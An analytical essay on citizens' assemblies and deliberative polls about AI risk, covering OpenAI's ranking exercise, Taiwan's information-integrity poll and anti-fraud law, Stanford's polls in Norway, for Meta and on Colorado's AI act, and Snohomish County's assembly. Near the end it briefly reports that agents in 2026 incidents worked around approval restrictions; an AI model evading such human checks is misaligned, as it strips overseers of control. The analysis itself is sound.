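The finding that people care more about governance than about specific risks is weaker than it sounds, because it compares remedies with risks. For example, a voter who fears AI takeover above everything else might have to choose between "outside experts can monitor AI systems" and "AI does not develop survival instincts" (both statements are invented). The voter may well pick monitoring, because it is a practical way to prevent a takeover and would help with other problems too. The vote then counts for oversight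 and against "Advanced AI", although the voter chose oversight out of fear of advanced AI. A remedy that works against many risks has an advantage over any one of them, so its win does not show which risk voters had in mind.

A more conventional poll from the same month gives an idea of what the ranking missed. On 2 and 3 June 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked American adults whether they agreed with the May 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% agreed. Of the people who disagreed and explained why, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Many others thought other threats were more urgent, or that AI was not yet a threat but might become one.

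A majority of Americans endorsed a comparison between AI and nuclear war in the same month that a statement comparing AI to nuclear weapons came third from bottom on All Our Ideas. These results are compatible. Respondents could agree that something should be a priority without giving up anything else, whereas each vote on All Our Ideas meant rejecting another concern. The two statements also ask for different things, since a person can want governments to take extinction seriously without wanting them to license chatbots as they would nuclear weapons. Grammar may have played a part too, because a vote for the All Our Ideas statement was, read literally, a vote to make sure that "AI models are dangerous".

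### Two groups with the same ranking

A ranking can reveal little about how strongly people feel about each risk. Suppose 100 people rate how badly they want to prevent four harms, on a scale from 0 to 10, and all of them give fraud 10, biased decisions 9.8, job loss 9.5 and an AI catastrophe 9. If they support any reasonable measure against a harm they rate above 5, they all support such measures against catastrophe, even though it ranks last.

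Now the 100 people vote on all six pairs, always choosing the harm they rate higher. Each harm appears in 300 contests. Fraud wins all of them and scores 99.7. Bias wins 200 and scores 66.6, job loss wins 100 and scores 33.4, and catastrophe wins none and scores 0.3. All 100 people would support compulsory safety tests, an emergency shutdown system and a halt to development if the tests went badly, yet a newspaper could report that the public puts AI catastrophe last by a huge margin.

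Another 100 people rate the same harms 10, 4, 2 and 0. They cast the same votes and produce the same scores, but they would support only measures against fraud.

Whether this matters depends on the decision. A company with the money for one new evaluation needs only the ranking, and should start with fraud in either case. A legislature could not learn from the scores whether voters would accept strict rules to prevent catastrophe, and might well draw the wrong conclusion. The Collective Intelligence Project designed its exercise for decisions like the company's, so the mistake is to use the results for decisions like the legislature's.

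Surveys that rate each concern separately do better on this point. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, which runs online psychological studies, asked Americans about 16 concerns over AI, one at a time. A single dominant factor lay behind the answers, meaning that people who worried a lot about one thing tended to worry a lot about the others. Three quarters of respondents averaged above "somewhat concerned". Forced choices would not reveal either result. Ratings have their own weakness, which is that people use the scale differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 4.

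A pairwise vote also doesn't show why a risk ranks low. Voters may consider it unlikely, mild or distant, or think that nothing can be done about it. The expert survey behind MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* separates some of these reasons. For each of 24 risks, experts estimated the probability of harm at five levels of severity, which distinguishes a risk that is probably minor but could be catastrophic from one that is reliably moderate. Members of the public would find such estimates hard to make in a few minutes on a phone, but comparing speculative risks with present ones requires this kind of information.

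### What participants did not hear or discuss

The alignment assembly had little in common with a citizens' assembly. No experts briefed the participants, who voted alone, relying on what they already knew or believed in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. Saffron Huang, the project's other co-founder, acknowledged in the OpenAI Forum conversation that a demographically representative sample includes more people with little background in the subject and requires more education. Some votes may also have come from outside the sample, because OpenAI sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. The report does not explain how their answers relate to those of the 1,000.

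The only discussion was a roundtable between OpenAI and six participants, who were not randomly selected. Participants could volunteer when they took the survey. The organisers spoke to each of the first few volunteers for 15 to 30 minutes to check that they were serious, then invited six. PDIS, a digital innovation office in the Taiwanese government, published a transcript in which a speaker generously calls the roundtable an "online deliberative forum" whose agenda the 1,000 participants had set.

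The roundtable was small, but it produced information that the votes could not. One participant, who used ChatGPT daily, compared it to satellite navigation, which has left people less able to find their own way, and feared it would do the same to independent thought. Another was surprised to learn that chatbots do not generally update themselves from their conversations, so he could not teach one anything lasting. He wished this information were public. If a regular user could be mistaken about something so basic, many of the 1,000 voters probably had similar gaps in their knowledge, and a short briefing could have filled some of them.

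Another participant worried that AI would come to make better decisions than people in every area, and that governments would rely on it until people "lose control over our life". The organisers classed this as over-reliance, the most popular concern in the exercise. It could equally be classed as loss of control, since it describes people gradually handing over power, without a hostile machine. Over-reliance looks like a present risk in the results because it brings to mind students and office workers, but some of the people who voted for it may have been thinking much further ahead.

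Moderation removed some opinions altogether. The organisers set their criteria in advance and published them. They deleted duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and statements they could not act on. Their example of the last kind is that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL".

The deletion is understandable, because no evaluation could follow from a call to stop AI development and OpenAI was not going to close. But companies and governments can stop development, and the rule judged the statement by the purposes of this one exercise. The rule also worked unevenly. The demand to scrap all regulation stayed in the pool, came last with a score of 20, and became the main evidence that people reject a "Wild West" approach to AI. The public never voted on the opposite demand, to stop development. It might have done badly, as the nuclear comparison did, or it might have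 found more support than OpenAI would have liked. People who fear a catastrophe are among the likeliest to want AI development to stop, so the deletion removed one of their plainest ways to say so.

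## How the question set limits on the answers in Taiwan

When the organisers of the OpenAI exercise deleted a call to stop AI development, they at least had to read it first. A commissioner can keep a concern out of the results much earlier, by choosing the question. The power to decide what a group discusses is known as agenda setting, and in a mini-public most of it lies in the remit. Someone who reads only the recommendations cannot tell whether the members considered a risk unimportant or had no opportunity to raise it. (Framing, the way organisers present a question they have already chosen, is a separate influence.)

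Taiwan is a good test because its Ministry of Digital Affairs asked a broad question about AI in 2023 and a narrow one in 2024. In May 2023 the ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, joined the Collective Intelligence Project's alignment assemblies. The cabinet was drafting a basic law on AI at the time, and the ministry's *Alignment Assemblies* gives the aim as a public consensus on the needs and risks of AI.

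### The broad question of 2023

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs began with online voting on Polis. By 1 August 2023, the site had collected 126 statements and 8,591 votes from 403 people. The ministry's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* gives the wording of 22 of them, chosen because voters largely agreed on them or were divided.

Of those who voted on each statement, 95% wanted AI-generated content to carry labels showing its sources, and 92% thought the final judgement should stay with humans. Voters were more divided over whether fear of new technology is exaggerated (55% agreed, 34% disagreed). The most drastic prediction among the 22 statements was that AI would bring a "no-truth era" in which people give up on finding out what is true (42% agreed, 36% disagreed). None of the 22 mentions extinction or AI that escapes human control. One of the other 104 statements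 may have done so, but a statement that drew only moderate agreement would have missed both lists.

A team from National Chengchi University then chose six themes for face-to-face workshops, based on the Polis votes, news coverage and research trends. The themes were the government's use of AI, legal supervision, telling true information from false, open data, intellectual property, and AI's effects on education and thinking. Employment, weapons and loss of control had no themes of their own.

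The workshops took place in Taipei and Tainan in August and September, with 95 participants in total. Each began with a short play about everyday trouble with AI. In one scene an employee enters a photo competition with an AI-assisted image, and in another a schoolboy's face-altering software is used to mock him. Participants then sat at six tables, one per theme, with experts and facilitators. They discussed benefits and risks, then policy tools.

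Most participants were volunteers who had contributed to the ministry's Ideathon, an ideas competition. More than 60% worked in digital technology or design, 61% were men and 87% were under 50. The ministry planned to use one of the topics in the next Ideathon, so participants spent part of their time discussing whether contests should have separate categories for work made with AI.

The ministry published two sets of main concerns, apparently one per workshop. One set covers whether workers or their employers benefit if AI saves labour, the difficulty of recognising false information, and the danger that AI assistance will limit people's thinking and creativity. The other covers the skill of checking data, the need to modernise industry, and national regulation.

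Work came first in one list even though no table had it as a theme. When a question is broad and people talk face to face, they can bring in subjects the organisers left out, so the organisers do not fully control the agenda. Some of the concerns were also long-term. The effect of AI on students' thinking may take decades to show, and the organisers had asked about it in those terms. But these are gradual harms that have arguably begun. Neither list includes sudden catastrophe or loss of control. This is very weak evidence that the Taiwanese public did not care about those risks, because there were 95 participants, mostly technology enthusiasts, and the tables were assigned to other subjects.

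The organisers were dissatisfied with the broad format. Many participants had too little practical experience of AI to discuss its problems in depth, and the conversation drifted from social effects to policy procedures. The organisers advised focusing on a single topic, occupation or industry next time.

### The narrow question of 2024

The ministry's next exercise did have a single topic, the use of AI to protect "information integrity", meaning the accuracy and trustworthiness of what people see online. The ministry commissioned National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University to run a deliberative poll with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on 23 March 2024. The university and Stanford had already run one on responsible AI innovation, in 2022 according to the ministry and in 2023 according to *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024).

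Recruitment was much better than for the workshops. The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random mobile numbers through the government's official messaging service and received 1,760 valid responses, fewer than one per hundred messages. They selected participants by age, sex and region, and added people who work in the digital industry. On the day, 447 people attended, and 436 of them completed both the before and after questionnaires.

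The sample resembled the population on the traits the organisers had selected for, but less so on others. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* reports that 88% of participants had at least a college degree. Almost 93% needed a computer or the internet for their work, compared with about 54% of employees nationally, which the organisers had meant to match. As a result, people who rarely go online had little say in the poll, which was about online deception.

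Seven academics had reviewed the briefing materials in February. On the day, participants watched two short videos and met in 44 online groups of about ten on Stanford's platform, where software managed the speaking time. Twelve of the groups were made up of digital workers. Each group chose two questions for a panel of academics from fields such as computer science, AI law and linguistics.

The groups discussed four topics. One was whether to strengthen self-regulation by large platforms or supervision by the government. The other three were how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to information integrity, to help users maintain it and to raise its standards, which presupposed that platforms should use AI. Participants who thought the remedy was less AI could support a proposal to suspend systems that broke the standards, but they had few other options.

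The organisers also sorted the groups' questions for the experts into ten main concerns. Participants wanted to know whether the criteria for auditing AI would be public, how Taiwan could enforce fines on foreign companies, and whether the fines would exceed the profits from breaking the rules. They asked how a government could judge what is true without suppressing free speech. Some of these questions are awkward for the ministry that commissioned the poll. All ten concerns are about regulating AI and online information, and the closest to a long-term risk is whether government technology can keep up with AI.

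### Opinions before and after

Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10, and the ministry counted ratings of 6 or more as agreement. It published the final percentage and the change, so the starting figures below are the final percentage minus the change.

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should require users to label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| The government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
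| Platforms should bear primary responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should impose substantial fines on offending platforms | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| An independent citizens' group should oversee fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |
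| AI has a positive effect on my work environment | 59.8% | 71.3% |
| AI has a negative effect on my daily life | 16.1% | 34.9% |

Support for most of the proposals was very high at the start and fell slightly, which the ministry describes as a move towards caution. Support rose for only a few, including technology that detects AI-generated content, which gained 2.6 points to reach 89%. Support for disclosing algorithms fell much further, by 27.5 points in one afternoon. The ministry does not explain why. Participants may have heard that publishing algorithms would also help people evade them, but this is a guess. The ministry describes no control group, though few outside events could have moved opinion that far on one proposal and hardly at all on the others.

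The poll did not settle its opening question. Most participants agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility (85.3%), and most also agreed that the government should (86.2%). The two figures add up to 171.5%, so at least 71.5% of participants must have agreed with both. A forced choice, like the one on All Our Ideas, would have shown which they preferred. Without one, the government could cite the result to support giving primary responsibility to either one.

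More participants saw both good and bad effects of AI after the discussion than before. The share who saw a negative effect on their daily lives doubled, but the published answers do not show which harms they meant.

### From the poll to the anti-fraud law

At the time, fraudulent advertisements with fake celebrity endorsements were a serious problem in Taiwan. One used the image of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. On 17 April 2024, less than four weeks after the poll, the ministry discussed the results with international technology companies. The companies described their tools for marking AI-generated content and said they were willing to submit language models to the ministry's new AI evaluation centre. On 9 May the cabinet approved a package of anti-fraud bills (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content*, 2024). The Fraud Crime Hazard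 Prevention Act came into force on 31 July.

*Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a summary by the law firm Winkler Partners, says that large platforms must verify who places and pays for each advertisement. Digital signatures are one accepted method. Advertisements must disclose any AI-generated likeness of a person. Once platforms learn of a suspected scam, they have 24 hours to remove or block it, and if they fail to, they may have to compensate victims jointly with the advertiser. Fines run from NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about 7,000 to 345,000 US dollars), and in serious cases the government may restrict a platform's traffic.

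The ministry first applied the law to Google, Meta, LINE and TikTok. In May 2025 it fined Meta NT$1 million over two Facebook advertisements that did not identify the advertiser or the funder. The duties were extended to Threads, Meta's text-based app, on 15 September 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

The official documents offer only modest evidence of the poll's influence. The ministry wrote that feedback from citizens and companies "aligns with" the cabinet's draft, and it pointed to the disclosure of AI-made likenesses as something the public expected. This fits fairly well with the poll, in which 89.7% wanted AI-generated content labelled, but it does not show that the poll led to the bill. The act is also narrower than the poll. Participants discussed false information of every kind, while the act covers fraud and its platform duties centre on advertisements.

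Political deepfakes remained under a separate law from May 2023. It lets election candidates ask the police to examine a suspected fake and then demand its removal. Lin (2026), in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*, found that nobody had reported a case through this procedure in three years, and blamed free-speech safeguards that made it hard to use.

### Tang's account of the poll

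In later talks, Tang has given a simpler and more impressive account. Tang said the text messages contained one open question about how to solve the problem together. According to Tang's website, *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, the citizens arrived at three measures: label unsigned advertisements as probable scams, hold platforms liable for victims' losses, and slow down the connections of services that refuse to comply. Tang has said that more than 85% were happy with this package, that the remaining 15% could live with it, and that it became law.

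All three ideas have counterparts in the act. But the ministry's published results include no vote on a package and no figures for compensation or slower connections. Several proposals, including fines for platforms, each received about 85% support. The results also do not show that the other 15% found the proposals acceptable, since that group includes everyone who was neutral or opposed.

The three measures may have come from the group discussions, which the questionnaire could not capture. Tang describes software that combined the groups' proposals on the same day. The open question in the text message is also compatible with the four set topics, if the replies helped to shape them. However, part of the package was already in progress. On 27 March 2024, four days after the poll, Tang told Stanford students about plans to require digital signatures from advertisers (transcript in SayIt,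 2024). While still minister, before the act passed, Tang also spoke of an investment-scam law that made Facebook answerable for victims' losses. Most likely, the poll gave public backing to ideas the government was already pursuing, and perhaps added to them. Tang also points out that members of parliament debated the proposals themselves before passing them.

Tang's claims about results need similar care. Tang has cited official sources for a fall of more than 94% in deepfake investment scams in 2025, and has elsewhere called the problem solved. A September 2026 statement from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*, gives different measures. For example, Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. Removals measure how much the platforms caught, so people may still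 see far fewer scams than before. But fraudsters were clearly still trying, and the ministry was still asking platforms for better defences. Even a 94% fall would be stronger evidence for the law's effect than for the poll's.

In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) introduces an October interview with Tang for Lawfare, a law and policy publication, by arguing that ordinary polls indicate only broadly how the public would judge particular proposals. The Taiwanese poll was more informative because it gave a percentage for each of many specific measures.

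### The price of a narrow question

The organisers had good reasons to narrow the question. The broad workshops of 2023 had produced little that civil servants could turn into rules. Scam advertisements were widespread, and Tang has explained that a country proud of its internet freedom could not respond with censorship from above, so the government asked citizens what to do instead. The ministry could also act on the answers, because it was becoming the regulator of advertising platforms. It had opened its AI evaluation centre in December 2023 and wanted to know what the centre should test, and 87.9% of participants supported adding information integrity to the criteria.

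The ministry chose false information as the AI problem to discuss, and the participants decided what to do about it. The poll therefore did not measure how they ranked AI risks. All 447 participants could have privately feared loss of control far more than deepfakes and still given exactly the same answers, so the poll does not prove that Taiwanese citizens put deepfakes first.

Neither the 2023 stage nor the 2024 poll shows whether citizens would put deepfakes above loss of control. The 2023 stage asked an open question, but its participants were volunteers and nobody asked them to rank the risks. The 2024 poll drew a random sample and gave it a fixed agenda. To find out, the ministry would have had to put the open question to the random sample and brief participants on both dangers. A smaller change would have been to add one question asking participants to choose among several AI risks.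 But because the briefing covered only information integrity, their answers on loss of control would have been no better informed than those in an ordinary poll.

A narrow question can also address a speculative risk, however. In September 2026, a Japanese television programme asked Tang, who by then had also proposed a global citizens' assembly on AI with the political theorist Hélène Landemore, whether AI would lead to human extinction. According to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang answered that irreversible damage would be very bad whether or not it ended in extinction. Tang also argued that computing power meant for the least understood forms of AI should go to uses known to be safe. Whether governments should require this is as specific a question as whether platforms should label deepfakes, and the ministry could put it to a random sample in the same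 way.

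## How American participants changed their minds after briefing

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs described no control group for its 2024 poll, so readers had to judge how much of the change in opinion came from the discussion. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which helped run that poll, has surveyed control groups in several of its other polls on AI, including two with American participants. A control group supports only a fairly narrow claim. Some of the clearest figures showing this come from a small 2022 deliberative poll in Norway, which James Fishkin and Alice Siu of the Stanford lab worked on with Norwegian researchers.

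### Subtracting the control group

In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (2024), Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues asked Norwegians whether the state should use AI to decide where refugees settle, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to parole. The events took place in June and September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Both deliberators and controls rated their support for each use from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), so 4 is neutral.

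The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives these average ratings for the use of AI in parole decisions:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 deliberators | 3.583 | 4.487 | +0.904 |
| 89 controls | 3.494 | 3.424 | −0.070 |

The effect of deliberating is the deliberators' change minus the controls' change:

(4.487 − 3.583) − (3.424 − 3.494) = 0.904 − (−0.070) = 0.974

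Deliberation therefore raised support by almost a point, moving the average deliberator from slightly against AI in parole decisions to slightly in favour. The controls hardly moved, so subtracting their change makes little difference here. If a scandal about a parole algorithm had broken between the two surveys and pushed the controls down by half a point, the same rise among the deliberators would have counted as an effect of 1.4 points.

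In the researchers' own statistical model, the effect for the three uses of AI is between 0.85 and 1.0 points, with a margin of error of roughly half a point. The model assumes that, without deliberating, the deliberators would have changed as little as the controls. That is plausible in Norway, where the two groups were similar on most traits, although the deliberators rated their own knowledge of AI slightly higher at the outset.

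A control group helps show that the event changed opinions, but it doesn't make the final level of support representative. The Norwegian researchers drew 24,001 names at random and ended up with 207 participants, of whom 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn. Reweighting the answers by age, sex and county barely changed the results, but the weights did not include education. The study is good evidence that learning about AI raised support among the sort of people who attend such events. Concluding that Norwegians in general would accept AI in parole decisions would mean assuming that people without higher education would have reacted the same way.

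Comparing the deliberators with the controls also cannot show which part of the process raised support. Arnesen and colleagues connect the rise to knowledge, and the deliberators did rate their own knowledge of AI about 0.4 points higher afterwards on a five-point scale, while the controls' rating did not change. But the deliberators had read, talked and listened to experts, and any of these might have changed their minds. The study also did not cover long-term risk. The organisers chose three decisions that officials already make every day, and the obvious dangers in them, such as bias against certain prisoners, are present ones.

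### Meta's forums on chatbots

Meta had already worked with the Stanford lab on a forum about bullying in virtual worlds before it held one on chatbots in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekend of online deliberation with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, four countries that Meta chose. Another 1,108 people served as controls.

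The American part shows how a well-designed control group can still end up different from the group it should match. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 4,082 people from its online panel, and 1,357 of them said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 968 of these and kept the other 389 as controls. This was sensible because people in both groups had volunteered, so the comparison was not between keen people and indifferent ones. But only 393 of those invited took part and answered the final survey, along with 238 of the controls. A weekend of discussion takes much more effort than a second questionnaire, so the two remaining groups may have differed in ways that mattered. YouGov weighted both to match the population on age, gender, race and education, but this cannot correct for an unusual interest in technology.

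Over the weekend, the share of American deliberators who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, and agreement that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 points. Before the event, the most widely accepted statement about chatbots was that they may misinterpret questions or answer them wrongly. Afterwards, it was that they save companies time and resources. The share who had used ChatGPT or a similar tool rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, presumably because some participants tried one for the event.

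These figures are the deliberators' raw changes, with nothing subtracted. The participants rated 38 proposals in four countries, for a total of 152 comparisons. If the weekend had changed nobody's mind, seven or eight of these would still have passed the usual test of statistical significance by chance, so a significant shift on one proposal is weak evidence. The warmer view of AI is more convincing because it appeared in all four countries, with rises of 4.1 to 8.8 points.

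Chang and colleagues also ask readers to consider more than the shifts, since an opinion that participants still hold after a weekend of counterarguments is a considered judgement too. That is fair, but the finding in such cases is a level of support, which is only as reliable as the sample.

All 38 proposals concerned how a chatbot should treat its user. *Navigating the Future of AI*, published by Stanford CDDRL, the university centre that houses the lab, lists questions such as which sources chatbots should draw on, whether they should learn from past conversations, and whether people should be allowed to use them for romantic relationships. The closest the survey came to a long-term risk was a statement that students would lose their ability to think critically, and American agreement with it fell by just 0.7 points. The agenda did not cover whether companies should build more capable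 systems, or how quickly.

### Talking to people and talking to a chatbot

A later experiment, reported in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), gives some idea of which part of the process changes minds. It used 65 proposals from four Stanford polls, 34 of them from the American part of Meta's chatbot forum. Of the 4,088 Americans recruited through Prolific, about three quarters discussed one of the topics with a chatbot, while the rest talked to a chatbot about travel as a control. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

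Across the proposals, people who had discussed a topic with a chatbot tended to move in the same direction as the earlier deliberators. The researchers found this pattern on the questions from Meta's forum and on the older political ones, but not among those who had talked about travel. Since a person alone with a chatbot encounters facts and arguments but no other citizens, it seems likely that a good part of the shift in a deliberative poll also comes from the facts and arguments, not from a wish to agree with other participants. However, the evidence concerns average movement across many questions, so we can infer little from it about any particular one.

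The two experiences did differ in their effect on partisan disagreement. In the Stanford polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, while after the chatbot conversations it barely changed (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, and it pools questions about chatbots with much more partisan ones about taxes and voting. Still, the result fits the usual argument for bringing people together, that they learn why their opponents think as they do.

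The direction of the change matters when using such polls to rank AI risks. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, summarises earlier research and notes that deliberative polling can make people more optimistic about AI. The likely reason is that organisers briefed participants on uses of AI. Company sponsorship is a less likely explanation, because the Norwegian poll, which was about public services, produced a similar result after the same kind of briefing. Someone with only a vague idea of "algorithms in welfare" learns that the program would help decide whom to invite to a meeting, and finds this less alarming. None of these polls included a briefing on how advanced AI might escape human control. Such a briefing would also replace a vague idea with a specific one, but there is no reason to expect it to be reassuring.

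Meta's later forums covered similar subjects. In October 2024, around 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered 19 proposals on AI agents, with a control group of around 1,000. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants wanted to choose actively whether an agent remembers their past behaviour, and were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks without telling them. Stanford CDDRL's *AI Wearables* describes a forum of 300 Americans and 250 Indians on privacy and user controls for devices such as AI-equipped glasses.

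### A poll on Colorado's AI law

In October 2025 the Stanford lab asked the public about a law rather than a product. The Colorado AI Act, passed in 2024, was the first American state law on AI in important decisions. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the act treats a system as "high-risk" if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", meaning one that significantly affects a person's access to things like a job, a loan, housing, insurance or health care. The act placed duties on developers, who build such systems, and on deployers, who use them. If a landlord relies on a program that scores prospective tenants, the software company is the developer and the landlord is the deployer.

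*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the design of a poll that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. The participants discussed AI in the workplace, health care and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of developers and deployers. The lab reports the changes in opinion separately, in its final report.

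The sample sizes limit which changes the poll could detect. Suppose three in ten people in every group switch sides on a proposal between the two surveys, in about equal numbers each way. Chance alone will usually produce an apparent effect, because the switches rarely cancel out exactly. With the national sample and its controls, an effect would have to reach about 10 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With the Colorado groups, where each participant counts for almost two points, it would have to reach about 20. If deliberation moved Coloradans by 12 points on landlords' use of AI, the poll would probably miss it, so failing to find an effect doesn't mean there was none. Nor could the poll reliably show that Coloradans, who would have lived under the law, reacted differently from other Americans.

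Liability was the hardest of these subjects to discuss in a weekend, because specialists had not settled it either. In March 2026 a Colorado working group recommended that developers and deployers share liability according to each one's part in what went wrong. KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) reported that one test was whether the deployer had used the system as its maker advertised or configured it. Two months later, EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reported that legislators had passed a bill repealing significant parts of the state's AI act and delaying the rest. By August, lawyers were discussing rules for the replacement. One question, according to the law firm Ogletree, was who bears the duties when a staffing agency runs the system and an employer relies on its output. Participants in the poll had given their views on a law that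 never took effect in the form they discussed.

Long-term risk was off the agenda because the act dealt with predictive systems, which score or sort people, rather than the generative models behind chatbots, which are the usual subject of worries about loss of control. Participants in a deliberative poll can ask the experts any question their group agrees on, so someone may have raised the wider danger. But the questionnaire was about the act's proposals, so a participant who left the weekend afraid of losing control of AI could have expressed that fear only by supporting stricter rules for landlords and hospitals.

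### What companies asked about AI agents

The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 dealt with a more advanced technology, AI agents. The companies involved were Meta, Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* openly described the commercial motive, which was to improve "product market fit" by showing companies what users want from agents. The forum was also meant to build trust and help the industry agree on standards.

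Participants were cautious about agents handling medical and financial tasks, but Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were more open to such uses if privacy was protected and the user gave final approval. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They preferred agents that adapt to the user's culture, and wanted the agent to ask about it instead of guessing from location or language, which is partly a preference about privacy. Neither the lab's summary nor Meta's gives percentages for these findings, so they don't show whether 55% or 90% of participants wanted an approval step. If half of the 503 participants came from each country, each national figure would have a margin of error of about six points.

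Academics and non-profits vetted the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. The vetters included the Center for Democracy and Technology (a digital rights group), researchers from Ashoka University and an institute of technology in Jodhpur, both in India, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which had run the OpenAI risk-ranking exercise. Some of them also served as experts in the live sessions. The Collective Intelligence Project had announced itself as a partner in the forum and also advised the companies, so it was not strictly an outside auditor. Nothing suggests that the briefing was slanted, but this kind of vetting checks whether the material treats the chosen question fairly, without examining the choice of question.

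That question, in Meta's words, was how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. It assumes that companies will build agents and people will use them, and the published findings mention no long-term risk. They come closest in participants' request for an approval step, which helps a human keep control of the agent, where mistakes would be expensive. An approval step works only if the agent stops and asks, and several of the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 involved agents that worked around similar restrictions. The forum took place about eight months too early for participants to have heard about those cases. If they had, they might have asked for something stronger, such as limits that the agent cannot change, or trusted agents with less.

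### The civic assembly in Snohomish County

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, used a different method on a smaller scale. Reporters at two public broadcasters, Cascade PBS and KNKX, had found local officials in Washington State using ChatGPT to answer emails, write speeches and draft policy. The county council backed a citizens' assembly on the subject, called a "civic assembly", and a non-profit called Civic Genius ran it over three weekends in May and June 2026. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, its remit was to consider how the county should use AI to make its services more effective and efficient.

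Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters to random addresses and used software to draw a representative group from the people who replied, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Members received $500 and childcare for about 40 hours of work. The organisers and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* give the number of members as 40, but reporters who followed the assembly counted 29. Some people may have dropped out, though none of these accounts explains the difference.

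The fullest description is KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), whose reporter also spoke to the assembly about the earlier investigation. Members heard from law and technology professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. The county executive kept county employees away to protect the assembly's independence. Several members thought this was a mistake because they were writing rules for people they couldn't question. They had also been surprised by how much AI the county already used, including cameras that read number plates and a program called Cora that suggests questions to emergency call operators.

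On the second weekend the members acted out imagined scenes. In one, a caller with a heart attack tried to get help from an obtuse AI operator. This harm is speculative by the general definition for AI risks, since humans still answer emergency calls in the county. It is also local and easy to picture, and the members drew up recommendations right after the performances. A scene about a power grid run by AI might have led to different proposals.

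Recommendations needed 80% support in the final vote to pass. Of more than 50, 35 passed, including rules that humans always make the final decision, that staff disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and that residents have legal recourse if the county leaks their data. A recommendation to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments or types of job, got 79%. If all 29 members voted, it got 23 votes and fell one short. In the final report, the organisers listed proposals with between 50% and 80% as having "broad support".

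Other disagreements were about how much risk to accept. One group proposed that the county stop using any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, while others wanted a limit closer to 5%. Lay people can reasonably set such a limit if someone tells them what kind of mistakes the system makes. A system that assesses emergency calls should have a stricter limit than one that answers questions about library opening hours.

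The evidence that members changed their minds comes from interviews, without a before-and-after survey or control group. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, had come to help the county make the most of AI and said he now gave more thought to its social effects. Hillary Moralez had hoped to "basically just stop everything". By the end she thought AI was useful for services such as translation and had concluded that stopping was not an option. The interviews can't show how much that conclusion came from the arguments and how much from the remit, which asked how the county should use AI and so made "not at all" an awkward answer.

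The environment was the clearest case of members raising a subject that the organisers had not planned to discuss at length. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, complained that whenever someone mentioned the impact of data centres, facilitators steered the group back to the topic. In *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026), Jillian Youngblood of Civic Genius defended this, saying the assembly existed to answer one specific question for the council. Rhodes and a few others then wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some argument the organisers printed them as an appendix, separate from the full assembly's 35 recommendations. Participants in a deliberative poll could not have added their own recommendations in this way.

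Neither account mentions anyone raising extinction or loss of human control over AI in general. The closest main recommendation is a "human oversight board" of independent experts, residents and county employees, which would classify each system by risk and decide how to audit it. Mhindra Lukka, an assembly member, explained that new issues would arise that the assembly had no time to consider. The board is a reasonable way for 29 people to deal with dangers they cannot foresee, but it would oversee only the county's own systems and could do nothing if a company in another state lost control of a powerful model.

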